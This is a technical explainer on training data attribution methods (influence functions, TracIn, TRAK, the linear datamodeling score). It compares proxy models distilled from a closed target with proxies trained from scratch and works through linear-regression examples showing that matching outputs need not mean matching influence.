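# Knowledge Distillation for Building Attribution Proxies, Compared with Training from Scratch

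## What training data attribution measures and why it uses a stand-in model

Training data attribution estimates how a machine learning model's output would change if its developer removed or reweighted particular training examples. Engineers use it to find mislabelled data and to choose what to train on next, and a company that licensed its texts to an AI developer might use it to work out what those texts were worth. The standard methods need the model's weights and the derivatives of its loss. A company that offers its model only through a web interface provides neither, and for a very large model, computing the derivatives can cost more than the investigator can spend. In either case, the investigator needs another way to estimate which training examples shaped an output.

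Investigators often compute attribution scores on a *proxy*, a substitute model that is usually smaller than the *target model*, the trained model whose behaviour they want to trace. They then apply those scores to the target. They can train the proxy on the target's training data alone, or also train it to imitate the target's outputs, which is called knowledge distillation.

### Leave-one-out influence

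Most attribution methods start from a simple counterfactual. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss (the error measure that training pushes down) of a model with weights $\theta$ on an example $z$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. Now delete one training example $z$, train again, and write $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the new weights. The leave-one-out influence of $z$ on a test example $z'$ is the resulting change in loss:

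$$L(z',\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z',\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means the model does worse on $z'$ when trained without $z$. Computing this directly takes one full training run per training example, which is infeasible at large scale.

The definition also has weaknesses. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that if the training set holds two near-copies of a document, deleting either one changes almost nothing, even when the pair together matters a great deal. Retraining is also noisy, and the variation between two runs on identical data can hide the effect of a single example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list this sensitivity to noise and the neglect of group effects among the reasons researchers increasingly question leave-one-out as a goal.

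### Three estimates built from gradients

Gradients make it possible to avoid retraining. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$ lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as that weight increases.

**Influence functions** come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. In place of deleting $z$, they add a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$ to its loss and work out how the optimal weights move. The answer is $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ per unit of $\epsilon$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, and the chain rule converts the movement of the weights into a predicted leave-one-out change:

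$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z',\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Koh and Liang's original formula has a minus sign because it measures the effect of adding weight to $z$; later papers often drop the sign and the factor $1/n$. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers it on $z'$. The inverse Hessian gives extra weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, since moving the parameters in those directions has little effect on the loss on the rest of the data.

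The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and weights exactly at its minimum. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, where these assumptions hold, Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely across the 500 training examples with the largest predicted influence. Neural networks violate both assumptions. Their Hessians may have no inverse, and developers usually stop training well short of a minimum. Practical versions therefore replace $H$ with a better-behaved matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal, but these changes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. The resulting estimates are still useful but rough. When Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type language models with and without the sentences that carry a given grammatical pattern or fact, the examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but did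 not always contain that pattern or fact.

**TracIn**, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, does without the counterfactual. It is closer to bookkeeping: follow the training run, and each time a step uses $z$, note how much the loss on $z'$ falls. If every step uses a single example, these amounts add up exactly to the total fall in loss on $z'$ over training. A gradient step moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so for small steps the fall is about $\eta$ times the inner product of the two gradients. Replaying every step would be impractical, and the working version sums over $k$ saved checkpoints (snapshots of the weights taken during training):

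$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(w_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla L(w_{t_i},z')$$

Here $w_{t_i}$ denotes the weights at the $i$-th checkpoint, and $\eta_i$ denotes the step size used around it. The formula does not require inverting a Hessian. On a small digit classifier, the approximated step-by-step changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. This supports the step-by-step approximation but does not test the effect of retraining without $z$.

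**TRAK** (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) matters most here because the main experiments on proxies use it. It approximates a neural network with a logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a formula for approximate leave-one-out influence. TRAK takes the model's output to be $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It then replaces $f$ with a linear approximation near the trained weights $\theta^\star$, which gives a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f$.

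These gradients are as long as the list of weights. TRAK therefore multiplies each one by a random matrix $P$, which shrinks it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving inner products. Write $\phi(z)=P^\top\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)$ for the shrunken gradient and stack those of all $n$ training examples as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. The score of training example $z_i$ for a test example $z$ is

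$$\tau(z)_i=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$$

The Gram matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which sums the outer products of the projected gradients over the training set, takes the place of the Hessian in influence functions. In the factor $1-p_i$, $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class for $z_i$, so an example that the model classifies correctly with near certainty gets a score near zero.

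The score from one trained model is noisy because part of the model's behaviour depends on the random seed rather than on any training example. To reduce this noise, Park and colleagues train $M$ models on different random subsets of the data. They average the last factor, $1-p_i$, over the models, separately average the expression before it, and multiply the two averages. For some tasks they also set small scores to zero.

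### Why output access is not enough

The three formulas combine gradients differently, but each needs a gradient for the test example and one for every training example. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built the attribution software in *dattri-LLM* around these gradients. An outsider with access to a model's output probabilities can compute the loss on any labelled example, but not the gradient, which measures how that loss would respond to a change in the weights. Computing it requires the weights themselves, which stay on the developer's servers. TracIn also needs snapshots of the model from the middle of training, and the full form of TRAK needs several retrained models.

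Outsiders know more about some models than others. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the main source on proxies for closed models, distinguishes several cases. The public knew GPT-3's general architecture and could query the model. For the music generator Suno, the public has only query access. Other developers describe a design in a blog post but release no model, and some internal systems, such as a bank's risk engine, reveal nothing.

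In all these cases, Zhang and colleagues assume that the investigator has the full training set, since otherwise there would be nothing to score. That is a large assumption for a commercial model. They cite disclosure laws in support, chiefly the EU's AI Act, but the Act only requires developers to provide detailed summaries of their training data, which can't be used to train a proxy. The assumption is more realistic when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its interface on data the customer supplied.

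An investigator could also skip the model and search the training set for texts that resemble the output. Park and colleagues compared the keyword-search formula BM25 with TRAK on a benchmark that measures how well a method finds the passages that state a given fact. BM25 scored 0.77 and TRAK scored 0.42. They then removed the passages that each method had picked and fine-tuned the language model again. Removing TRAK's picks cut accuracy on the affected questions by 34 percent, more than twice the drop from removing BM25's picks or even the passages that state the facts. A text that supports a statement is often not the text that led the model to make it. Finding the texts that did requires a method that depends on the model, and for a closed target that method needs a proxy.

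The other reason for using a stand-in model is that attribution on a large model takes a lot of storage and computing time, though this reason has been weakening. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports that a single training example's gradient in half precision takes up 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters and 62.4 GB for one with 32 billion. Gradients for a million examples on the larger model would fill about 62 petabytes. The paper's compression method reduces each gradient to about 116 KB and takes a quarter of a second per example on one Nvidia B200 chip, so a million examples would need about 116 GB and just under three days. Liu and colleagues ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 chips.

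The compute needed for retraining has not fallen in the same way. TRAK requires $M$ training runs, each followed by one pass of gradient computation. Heo and colleagues checked their scores against retrained models on GPT-2, but call the same check computationally prohibitive at the billion-parameter scale. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, have this compute requirement in mind when they describe attribution on a smaller model as common practice. A proxy therefore saves money for a developer with its own weights and enough hardware, and it is the only way for an outsider to get a gradient-based score.

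### Scoring the scores

A proxy is only worth using if its scores say something true about the target, and that calls for a test. The usual one is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues defined. It rests on the idea that good attribution scores should predict what happens when the training set changes. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, train a model on each, and record its output $f(z;\theta^\star(S_j))$ on the test example. For the prediction, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

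$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,z)=\rho\Big(\{f(z;\theta^\star(S_j))\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S_j}\tau(z)_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

A value of 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they carry no information about that order. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each subset to average out noise. They then averaged the LDS over 2,000 test examples.

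Suppose an attribution method run on the target model gives four training examples, A to D, the scores 3, 1, 0 and −2 for some test example, and the same method run on a proxy gives them 1, 2, 0 and −1. Someone then trains models with the target's configuration on four subsets of two examples each. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the highest value.

| Subset | Output after retraining | Sum of scores from the target | Sum of scores from the proxy |
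|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2.1 (2) | 4 (1) | 3 (1) |
| A, C | 2.6 (1) | 3 (2) | 1 (3) |
| B, C | 0.9 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (2) |
| C, D | 0.4 (4) | −2 (4) | −1 (4) |

With no ties, Spearman's correlation is $1-6\sum d^2/(m(m^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between the two ranks of a subset. The target's own scores swap the top two subsets, so $\sum d^2=2$ and the LDS is $1-12/60=0.8$. The proxy wrongly rates B above A. Its $\sum d^2$ is 6, so its LDS is 0.4. The LDS depends only on the order of the subsets, so a proxy isn't penalized for having gradients that are all ten times smaller than the target's.

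The last column of the table shows the version of the test that matters for proxies. The scores come from the proxy, and the outputs come from models with the target's configuration, retrained on the subsets. Zhang and colleagues use 50 subsets. The retrained models are not the target itself, which limits what the LDS can detect about one particular trained model.

The procedure requires access that outsiders lack, since nobody outside the developer can retrain a closed commercial model 50 times. Zhang and colleagues therefore use small open models, including an image classifier and GPT-2, and treat parts of them as hidden.

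LDS values in this literature also tend to be well below 1. The highest that Khaddaj and colleagues measured on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was about 0.21. They blame the limits of current attribution methods and the randomness of retraining, which no score could predict. A proxy's LDS therefore means little unless it is compared with the LDS of the same method run on a model with the target's own architecture.

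### Two ways to get a proxy

In *training from scratch*, the investigator trains the proxy on the same dataset as the target, using only the dataset's own labels. *Output distillation* uses the same data but adds a loss term that pulls the proxy's output probabilities towards the target's, so it requires permission to query the target. Investigators hope that a proxy which behaves more like the target will also have learned from the data in a more similar way, so that its ranking of the training examples will better match the target's. Does imitating the target give better attributions than training on the same data without it?

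## How a proxy is trained from scratch and how it is distilled

To build either kind of proxy, the investigator first guesses the target's design. Zhang and colleagues divide the design into an architecture family, such as the ResNet image classifiers or the Transformers behind language models, and the settings within that family, such as the number of layers. The investigator chooses both and runs an ordinary training loop. Distillation also uses the target's output probabilities on each training example and adds one term to the loss. The investigator has the weights of either proxy and can therefore run TRAK or another gradient method on it unchanged.

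TRAK averages over several models, so Zhang and colleagues trained ten copies of each image and music proxy and five of each language-model proxy. They trained each copy on half of the data.

The term "from scratch" applies only loosely to the language models, because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained checkpoints for three passes over WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. One of these checkpoints, DistilGPT2, is a distilled version of GPT-2, which served as the target after fine-tuning. This proxy had therefore already been trained on the outputs of pretrained GPT-2, even when its fine-tuning included no distillation term.

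### Which settings allow distillation

Zhang and colleagues number the situations an investigator may face. Querying the target here means getting its logits (the raw scores it turns into probabilities) or the probabilities themselves, not just generated text or a predicted class.

| Setting | Known about the target | Queries | Model used for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything, including the weights | Yes | The target itself |
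| 1 | Architecture family | Yes | Proxy from scratch or distilled |
| 2 | Architecture family | No | Proxy from scratch |
| 3 | Nothing | Yes | Proxy from scratch or distilled, in a guessed family |
| 4 | Nothing | No | Proxy from scratch, in a guessed family |
| 5 | Full design, but no trained model | No | Untrained or merely pretrained model of the same design |

Only settings 1 and 3 call for a distilled proxy. The investigator holds the full training set in all six.

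### The distillation loss

The loss goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted small models that predict as well as large ones, and attribution played no part in their work. With $z$ for a model's logits, the loss on one example is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{target}}\,\|\,p_{\text{proxy}}\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

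The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual loss on the dataset's label, computed at $T=1$. The temperature $T$ flattens both distributions in the first term, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Suppose the target and a half-trained proxy both classify a photograph of a cat.

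| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Target, probabilities at $T=1$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Target, probabilities at $T=2$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Proxy, logits | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Proxy, probabilities at $T=1$ | 0.844 | 0.042 | 0.114 |
| Proxy, probabilities at $T=2$ | 0.629 | 0.140 | 0.231 |

Both models predict the correct label, and the proxy's label loss is only $-\ln 0.844=0.17$. But the proxy rates "truck" above "dog", and the target does the reverse. At $T=2$ the KL divergence is 0.089, which the factor $T^2=4$ raises to 0.36. With $\alpha=0.9$ the total loss is about 0.34, of which the label term contributes 0.017. A step on the label term lowers the logits for both "dog" and "truck", whereas a step on the distillation term lowers "truck" and raises "dog".

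A higher temperature gives more weight to the unlikely classes. As the temperature grows without bound, the first term amounts to matching the logits, with each counting equally, as Hinton and colleagues showed. The factor $T^2$ compensates for gradients shrinking as the temperature rises. The best temperature depends on the student's size. On handwritten digits, a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, while for students with 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 2 throughout.

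At $\alpha=0$ the loss reduces to training from scratch. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99 for the image proxies and 0.9 for music and text, so their distilled proxies learned almost entirely from the target. Papers differ in which term $\alpha$ weights. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the label term, so $\alpha=0$ there means pure distillation.

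Papers also differ on the direction of the KL divergence. In the example, forward KL (from target to proxy) is 0.089 and reverse KL (from proxy to target) is 0.104. Forward KL penalises a proxy for giving little probability to answers that are likely under the target, while reverse KL penalises it for giving probability to answers that have almost none under the target. A proxy too small to match the target exactly therefore tends to spread its probability under forward KL and concentrate it on the likeliest answers under reverse KL. Hinton and colleagues and Stanton and colleagues use forward KL. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that, in recent work on language models, researchers increasingly prefer reverse KL.

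Zhang and colleagues write the KL divergence with the proxy as the first argument, which is reverse KL. This may be only a matter of notation. PyTorch's KL function takes the model's output first and the target second, the opposite of the mathematical convention, so forward KL in code is easy to write down as reverse KL. If Zhang and colleagues did use reverse KL, it could affect the attribution scores. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) suggests that reverse KL usually makes a student's predictions more concentrated than its teacher's. TRAK's scores include a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so a more concentrated proxy would shift weight away from the examples it classifies correctly.

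### What each procedure costs

Training a proxy from scratch uses compute only for the training runs. For distillation, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) counts the compute for three things: training the student, running the teacher on the student's data, and training the teacher. Here the teacher is the target model, which is already trained, so only the first two apply.

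By a common rule of thumb, training a model with $N$ parameters takes $6N$ operations per token (a word or piece of a word), and running it takes $2N$. The five DistilGPT2 proxies are each trained for three passes over half of the data. Together that makes 7.5 passes over the whole dataset, or $45N$ operations per token of the dataset, where $N$ is the size of one proxy. The target, GPT-2, has about 1.5 times as many parameters, so running it once over the data adds $3N$, or 7 percent. For a target 70 times the size of its proxy, that single pass would require $140N$, three times as much as all the training. An outsider has to pay query fees for this pass.

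One pass is enough only if the investigator stores the outputs and reuses them for every copy. An image classifier returns a few numbers per picture, but a language model returns one for every token in its vocabulary, at every position in the text. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate that storing these outputs for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3. At that rate of 128 kilobytes per token, a fine-tuning set of a million tokens would need a manageable 128 gigabytes. The alternative is to run the teacher during training. In their test with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a student a tenth of its size, this made training 2.9 times slower than without a teacher.

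Some interfaces return only the few most probable tokens, and treating the rest as having zero probability gives the student a distorted target. Anshumann and colleagues found that a student trained on the top 12 probabilities ended with a loss of 2.87, compared with 2.81 for a student trained without a teacher and 2.75 for one trained on the full distribution. Training on the top 12 also produced gradients that pointed 58 degrees away from those of full distillation, and the angle was still 30 degrees with the top 300. This is a bad sign for a proxy, which is built to supply gradients.

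One remedy, for an investigator who has the labels, is to assign the missing probability to the correct token. With the top 20 probabilities, this recovered 73 percent of the benefit of full distillation. A better remedy is to sample tokens at random from the teacher's distribution. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, the angle fell to 4 degrees and the loss matched full distillation. An outsider could draw these samples through an ordinary text interface, but would need many requests for every position in the training text.

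Busbridge and colleagues found that distilling from an existing teacher gives a better student than ordinary training until the data or compute passes a threshold that grows with the student's size. They measured how well the student predicts text, so their result doesn't show whether the extra compute for distillation leads to better attributions.

### When the teacher has seen the missing half

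TRAK trains proxies on random subsets of the data, which causes a problem only with distillation. A proxy distilled on half of the data may contain information about the other half, because the target was trained on all of the data and its outputs on the first half also depend on the second. A proxy trained from scratch on the same half contains no information about the other half beyond what the two halves share.

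Hinton and colleagues showed how much a student can learn from a teacher's outputs. They removed every 3 from a student's training set of handwritten digits and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for the remaining images. After they adjusted one parameter, its bias against 3s, the student recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. In speech recognition, a model trained on 3 percent of the data reached 44.5 percent accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0 percent with the outputs of a teacher trained on all the data. A model trained on the full dataset with ordinary labels reached 58.9 percent.

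A student could achieve this by learning only general patterns from the teacher, and nothing about particular examples. To rule that out, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, used data with no patterns to learn. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to memorise 6,000 random number sequences, each paired at random with one of 1,000 classes. A student trained on the teacher's outputs for half of the sequences correctly classified 52.4 percent of the other half, compared with 0.1 percent expected from guessing.

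The mechanism is simplest in a linear model. If the teacher has $d$ weights, its logits on $d$ independent inputs give a system of equations with a single solution. A student given those inputs and logits can recover the teacher's weights, and with them every label the teacher memorised.

The GPT-2 experiment used a temperature of 20. In a smaller experiment on modular arithmetic, Behrens and Zdeborová found that the leak disappears at very low temperatures, where the teacher's outputs look like ordinary labels. The leak may be weaker at the temperature of 2 that Zhang and colleagues used. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed that it also occurs with real photographs, using ResNet-9, the architecture of Zhang and colleagues' image target. They tried to infer from a student whether its teacher had trained on a picture the student had never seen.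 For one picture of a red parrot, the student's predictions on ten other images were enough to answer correctly 73 percent of the time. Most of those ten images had similar red hues but did not show birds. The leak grew with the temperature and with the similarity between the teacher's and student's datasets, and random halves of one dataset are very similar.

For TRAK, the leak matters most on unusual examples. Suppose a proxy trained from scratch gives a picture of an odd-looking cat a probability of 0.99 when the picture is in its half of the training data and 0.30 when it is not. Averaged over many proxies, the factor $1-p$ is about 0.36. If the target's outputs raise the 0.30 to 0.80, the average falls to about 0.11, and the picture's scores shrink to less than a third, other things being equal. This may not make them worse, because the logistic-regression formula behind TRAK takes $p$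 from a model trained on all the data, and a leaking teacher moves the average back towards that model's value. But Park and colleagues chose subsets partly to cope with duplicated examples, and the leak makes the subsets less effective for that purpose.

Zhang and colleagues define the target as a model trained on the whole dataset, which is the only model an outsider can query. They do not say whether this model taught the proxies trained on halves of the data or each half had its own teacher. If the full-data model was the teacher, it may have leaked information about the excluded half to each proxy, so any difference between the distilled and from-scratch proxies may reflect that leak as well as the imitation. A developer could avoid the problem by retraining the target on each half, but this would be very expensive. An outsider could train every proxy on the full data and vary only the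 random seed, but would lose the benefit of training on subsets.

### Which loss to use for the scores

Once the proxy is trained, the investigator must choose which loss's gradients to use in the attribution formula. For a proxy trained from scratch, the only natural choice is the label loss it was trained to minimise. A distilled proxy is trained on a mixture of two losses, so the investigator can use the gradients of either the loss on the dataset's labels or the loss on the teacher's outputs.

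In the cat example, the two gradients have opposite signs for the "dog" logit. The derivative with respect to that logit is 0.04 for the label loss and −0.21 for the distillation term, including its factor $T^2$. The label gradient describes how the proxy would respond to the photograph with its label, while the distillation gradient describes how it responded to the photograph with the target's output.

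TRAK, as Park and colleagues defined it, uses the labels, because the gradient of its output function, multiplied by $1-p$, is the negative gradient of the label loss. Zhang and colleagues kept this formula for their distilled proxies, so they scored the training examples with a loss that had a weight of only 0.01 or 0.1 when the proxies were trained. This mismatch can change how the examples rank.

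## Why matching outputs does not guarantee matching influence

Zhang and colleagues propose distilling a proxy from the target, but they warn that two models with very similar decision boundaries may have very different gradients on the same data. They propose distillation because a proxy that better approximates the target's decision boundaries should give more reliable attributions. The reasoning is that a training example's influence depends on the function the target learned, meaning the output it gives for each possible input, so a proxy that copies this function should copy the influences too.

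Even a student that copies its teacher's outputs perfectly may not match its influence, and real students copy only roughly. Influence compares the function a model learned with the function it would have learned from other data. Two models can therefore agree on every input and still change differently when a training example is removed. Linear regression shows this exactly, because it has a closed formula for the effect of removing an example.

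### Residual times kernel

Take a model that predicts $f(x)=\phi(x)^\top\theta$, a weighted sum of features $\phi(x)$, and choose the weights by least squares on examples $(x_i,y_i)$. Stack the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. The fitted prediction at a test input $x'$ is then a weighted sum of the labels:

$$f(x')=\sum_i k(x',x_i)\,y_i,\qquad k(x',x)=\phi(x')^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x)$$

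Raising the label $y_i$ by one raises the prediction at $x'$ by the kernel term $k(x',x_i)$. When $x'=x_i$, this term is the *leverage*, $h_i=k(x_i,x_i)$, which measures how much the prediction at $x_i$ depends on its own label.

Now remove example $i$, refit, and call the new function $f_{-i}$. If the example goes back in with the label $f_{-i}(x_i)$, which the refitted model already predicts, it adds no error and the fit stays where it is. Removing an example therefore has the same effect as changing its label from $y_i$ to $f_{-i}(x_i)$:

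$$f_{-i}(x')-f(x')=-k(x',x_i)\,\big(y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

The bracket still contains the refitted model. Setting $x'=x_i$ and rearranging gives $y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)=e_i/(1-h_i)$, where $e_i=y_i-f(x_i)$ is the ordinary residual. So

$$f_{-i}(x')-f(x')=-\,k(x',x_i)\,\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}$$

The residual depends only on the model's outputs and the labels. The kernel term and the leverage depend only on the features, which the outputs do not determine. A proxy that matches the outputs perfectly therefore has the right residuals but may have the wrong kernel.

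### Two models that agree on every input

Suppose two models are fit to the three points $(-1,0)$, $(0,-2)$ and $(1,2)$. Model A is a line through the origin, so its only weight is the slope. Model B is a line with an intercept. The best slope for A is $\sum xy/\sum x^2=2/2=1$. B has the same slope, and its intercept is 0 because the inputs and the labels both average zero. Both models are therefore $f(x)=x$ and give the same output on every query.

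Their kernels are $k_A(x',x)=x'x/2$ and $k_B(x',x)=1/3+x'x/2$. The table applies the formula to the prediction at $x=1$.

| Removed example | Residual (A and B) | $k_A$ | Leverage in A | Change in A | $k_B$ | Leverage in B | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1,0)$ | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | +1 | −1/6 | 5/6 | +1 |
| $(0,-2)$ | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +1 |
| $(1,2)$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | −5 |

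Refitting by hand confirms the last row. Without $(1,2)$, the best line through the origin is flat, so A's prediction at $x=1$ falls from 1 to 0. B becomes the line through $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-2)$, which has slope −2 and intercept −2, so its prediction falls to −4.

The disagreement is worse at $x=0$. A predicts 0 there whatever the data, so no training example has any influence. Removing the three examples one at a time changes B's prediction by −2, +1 and −2.

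If A is the target and B is the proxy, distilling B from A's outputs gives B the new training labels −1, 0 and 1. Its best fit is again $f(x)=x$. B now matches A's outputs exactly, but distillation hasn't changed its function, because B had already learned the same one from the original labels. When influence is computed with the original labels, B still gives +1, +1 and −5.

The previous section left open whether to score a distilled proxy with the dataset's labels or with the teacher's outputs. If the investigator uses the teacher's outputs and the student matches them exactly, every residual is zero, and so is every influence. If the student matches them imperfectly, the residuals are its copying errors. The scores would then tend to be largest for the examples the student imitates worst, which isn't what the investigator wants to know about the target.

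Scoring with the same mixture of losses that trained the student does not help in this example. With squared errors, putting a weight of $\alpha$ on the teacher's outputs is equivalent to training on the labels $\alpha f_A(x_i)+(1-\alpha)y_i$. This multiplies every residual and influence by $1-\alpha$, so at $\alpha=0.99$ the influences are +0.01, +0.01 and −0.05. They keep the same order and still disagree with A's.

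The original argument holds, and a distilled student inherits the target's influences, only if the target is retrained before distillation. If we remove $(1,2)$, retrain A on the other two points, and distil a new B from the retrained A at those two inputs, A becomes flat at zero and B copies it, so the prediction at $x=1$ changes by −1 in both models. B's change also matches A's when either of the other two examples is removed instead. But a score computed on a finished student holds the teacher fixed, and an outsider cannot retrain the teacher.

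### The same split in TRAK

TRAK's formula has the same two parts, because Park and colleagues start from the corresponding result for logistic regression. For inputs $x_i$, stacked as the rows of $X$, and probabilities $p_i$ of the correct class, the approximate leave-one-out influence is

$$\frac{x^\top(X^\top RX)^{-1}x_i}{1-x_i^\top(X^\top RX)^{-1}x_i\;p_i(1-p_i)}\,(1-p_i)$$

where $R$ is a diagonal matrix with the entries $p_i(1-p_i)$. The sign is the reverse of the one used above: a positive score means that removing the example lowers the output. The numerator is a kernel term, the denominator is one minus a leverage, and $1-p_i$ is the residual, the gap between the model's probability and certainty.

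TRAK replaces the inputs with the shrunken gradients. It also drops $R$ and the denominator, which Park and colleagues found had little effect on the scores. That leaves a kernel term, $\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)$, multiplied by the residual $1-p_i$.

The loss gradients that TracIn uses split in a similar way. Each is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's outputs, multiplied by the gradient of those outputs with respect to the weights. The derivative depends only on the outputs and the label, so a model that copies the outputs perfectly also matches the derivative. The gradient of the outputs depends on how the model computes them, so it can differ even when the outputs match.

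Distillation should therefore help when the proxy's kernel is already right but its confidences are wrong. Suppose the target gives the correct class of some training example a probability of 0.6, and a proxy trained from scratch gives it 0.9. The proxy's residual is 0.1 when it should be 0.4, so the example's score is a quarter of what it should be. If distillation lowers the proxy's probability to 0.6 without changing the kernel, the score will be correct. This could happen with a proxy that has the same design as the target but was trained for too long.

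However, an investigator with query access can correct a proxy's confidences without distillation. They can compute the target's residuals directly from its probabilities on the training examples, then multiply them by the kernel term of a proxy trained from scratch. This requires the same queries as distillation but no change to the training. Distillation is therefore worth using for attribution mainly if it also improves the kernel.

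For classifiers with more than two classes, part of such an improvement is almost automatic. TRAK's output function is $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Written in terms of the logits $z_j$, with $y$ for the correct class, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta f=\nabla_\theta z_y-\sum_{j\neq y}q_j\,\nabla_\theta z_j$$

where $q_j$ is the share of class $j$ in the probability that the model gives to wrong answers. These shares depend only on the outputs, so distillation can correct them. In the earlier example of the cat photograph, the target gives "dog" 88 percent of the wrong-answer probability, while the half-trained proxy gives it 27 percent and "truck" the rest. The proxy's gradient therefore mostly contrasts cats with trucks, and the target's mostly contrasts cats with dogs. After successful distillation the mixture would be right, although the gradients of the individual logits might still differ.

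With only two classes, the single wrong class always has a share of 1, so distillation has nothing to correct. This is the case in Zhang and colleagues' image task, where the classifier only tells cats from dogs. Their language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so distillation can improve the gradients more there.

### A student at the wrong minimum

Influence functions assume that the model sits at the minimum of the same loss that supplies the gradients. A distilled student sits, at best, at the minimum of the mixed loss, where

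$$\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}+(1-\alpha)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}=0$$

When a student is trained to minimise $\alpha$ times the distillation loss plus $1-\alpha$ times the label loss, the average gradient of the label loss at the minimum is $-\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ times the gradient of the distillation loss. It is zero only if the same weights minimise both losses. The logistic-regression formula behind TRAK assumes that it is zero.

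In the three-point example this does no harm, because B's best fit to A's outputs is also its best fit to the labels. But suppose the developer had started A at a slope of 4 and stopped training when the slope reached 2. A student B distilled from this target predicts $2x$. Its residuals on the original labels are 2, −2 and 0, and the formula gives influences of +2, +1 and 0 at $x=1$. The example $(1,2)$ appears to have no influence because the student's line passes through it, although it has the largest influence of the three when B is trained on the labels.

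Neural networks trained from scratch rarely reach an exact minimum of the label loss either, so the difference is one of degree. But their training does optimize that loss, whereas distillation with $\alpha=0.99$ gives it very little weight.

### Do teacher and student kernels match in practice?

Nothing in the algebra stops distillation from bringing the kernels closer. Whether it does so in real networks is a matter for measurement. The relevant object is the *tangent kernel*, the matrix of inner products between a model's output gradients on pairs of examples:

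$$K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta f(x')^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

A small gradient step on example $x$ changes the output at $x'$ by $-\eta\,K(x',x)$ times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at $x$. A large $K(x',x)$ means that training on one example strongly affects the output at the other.

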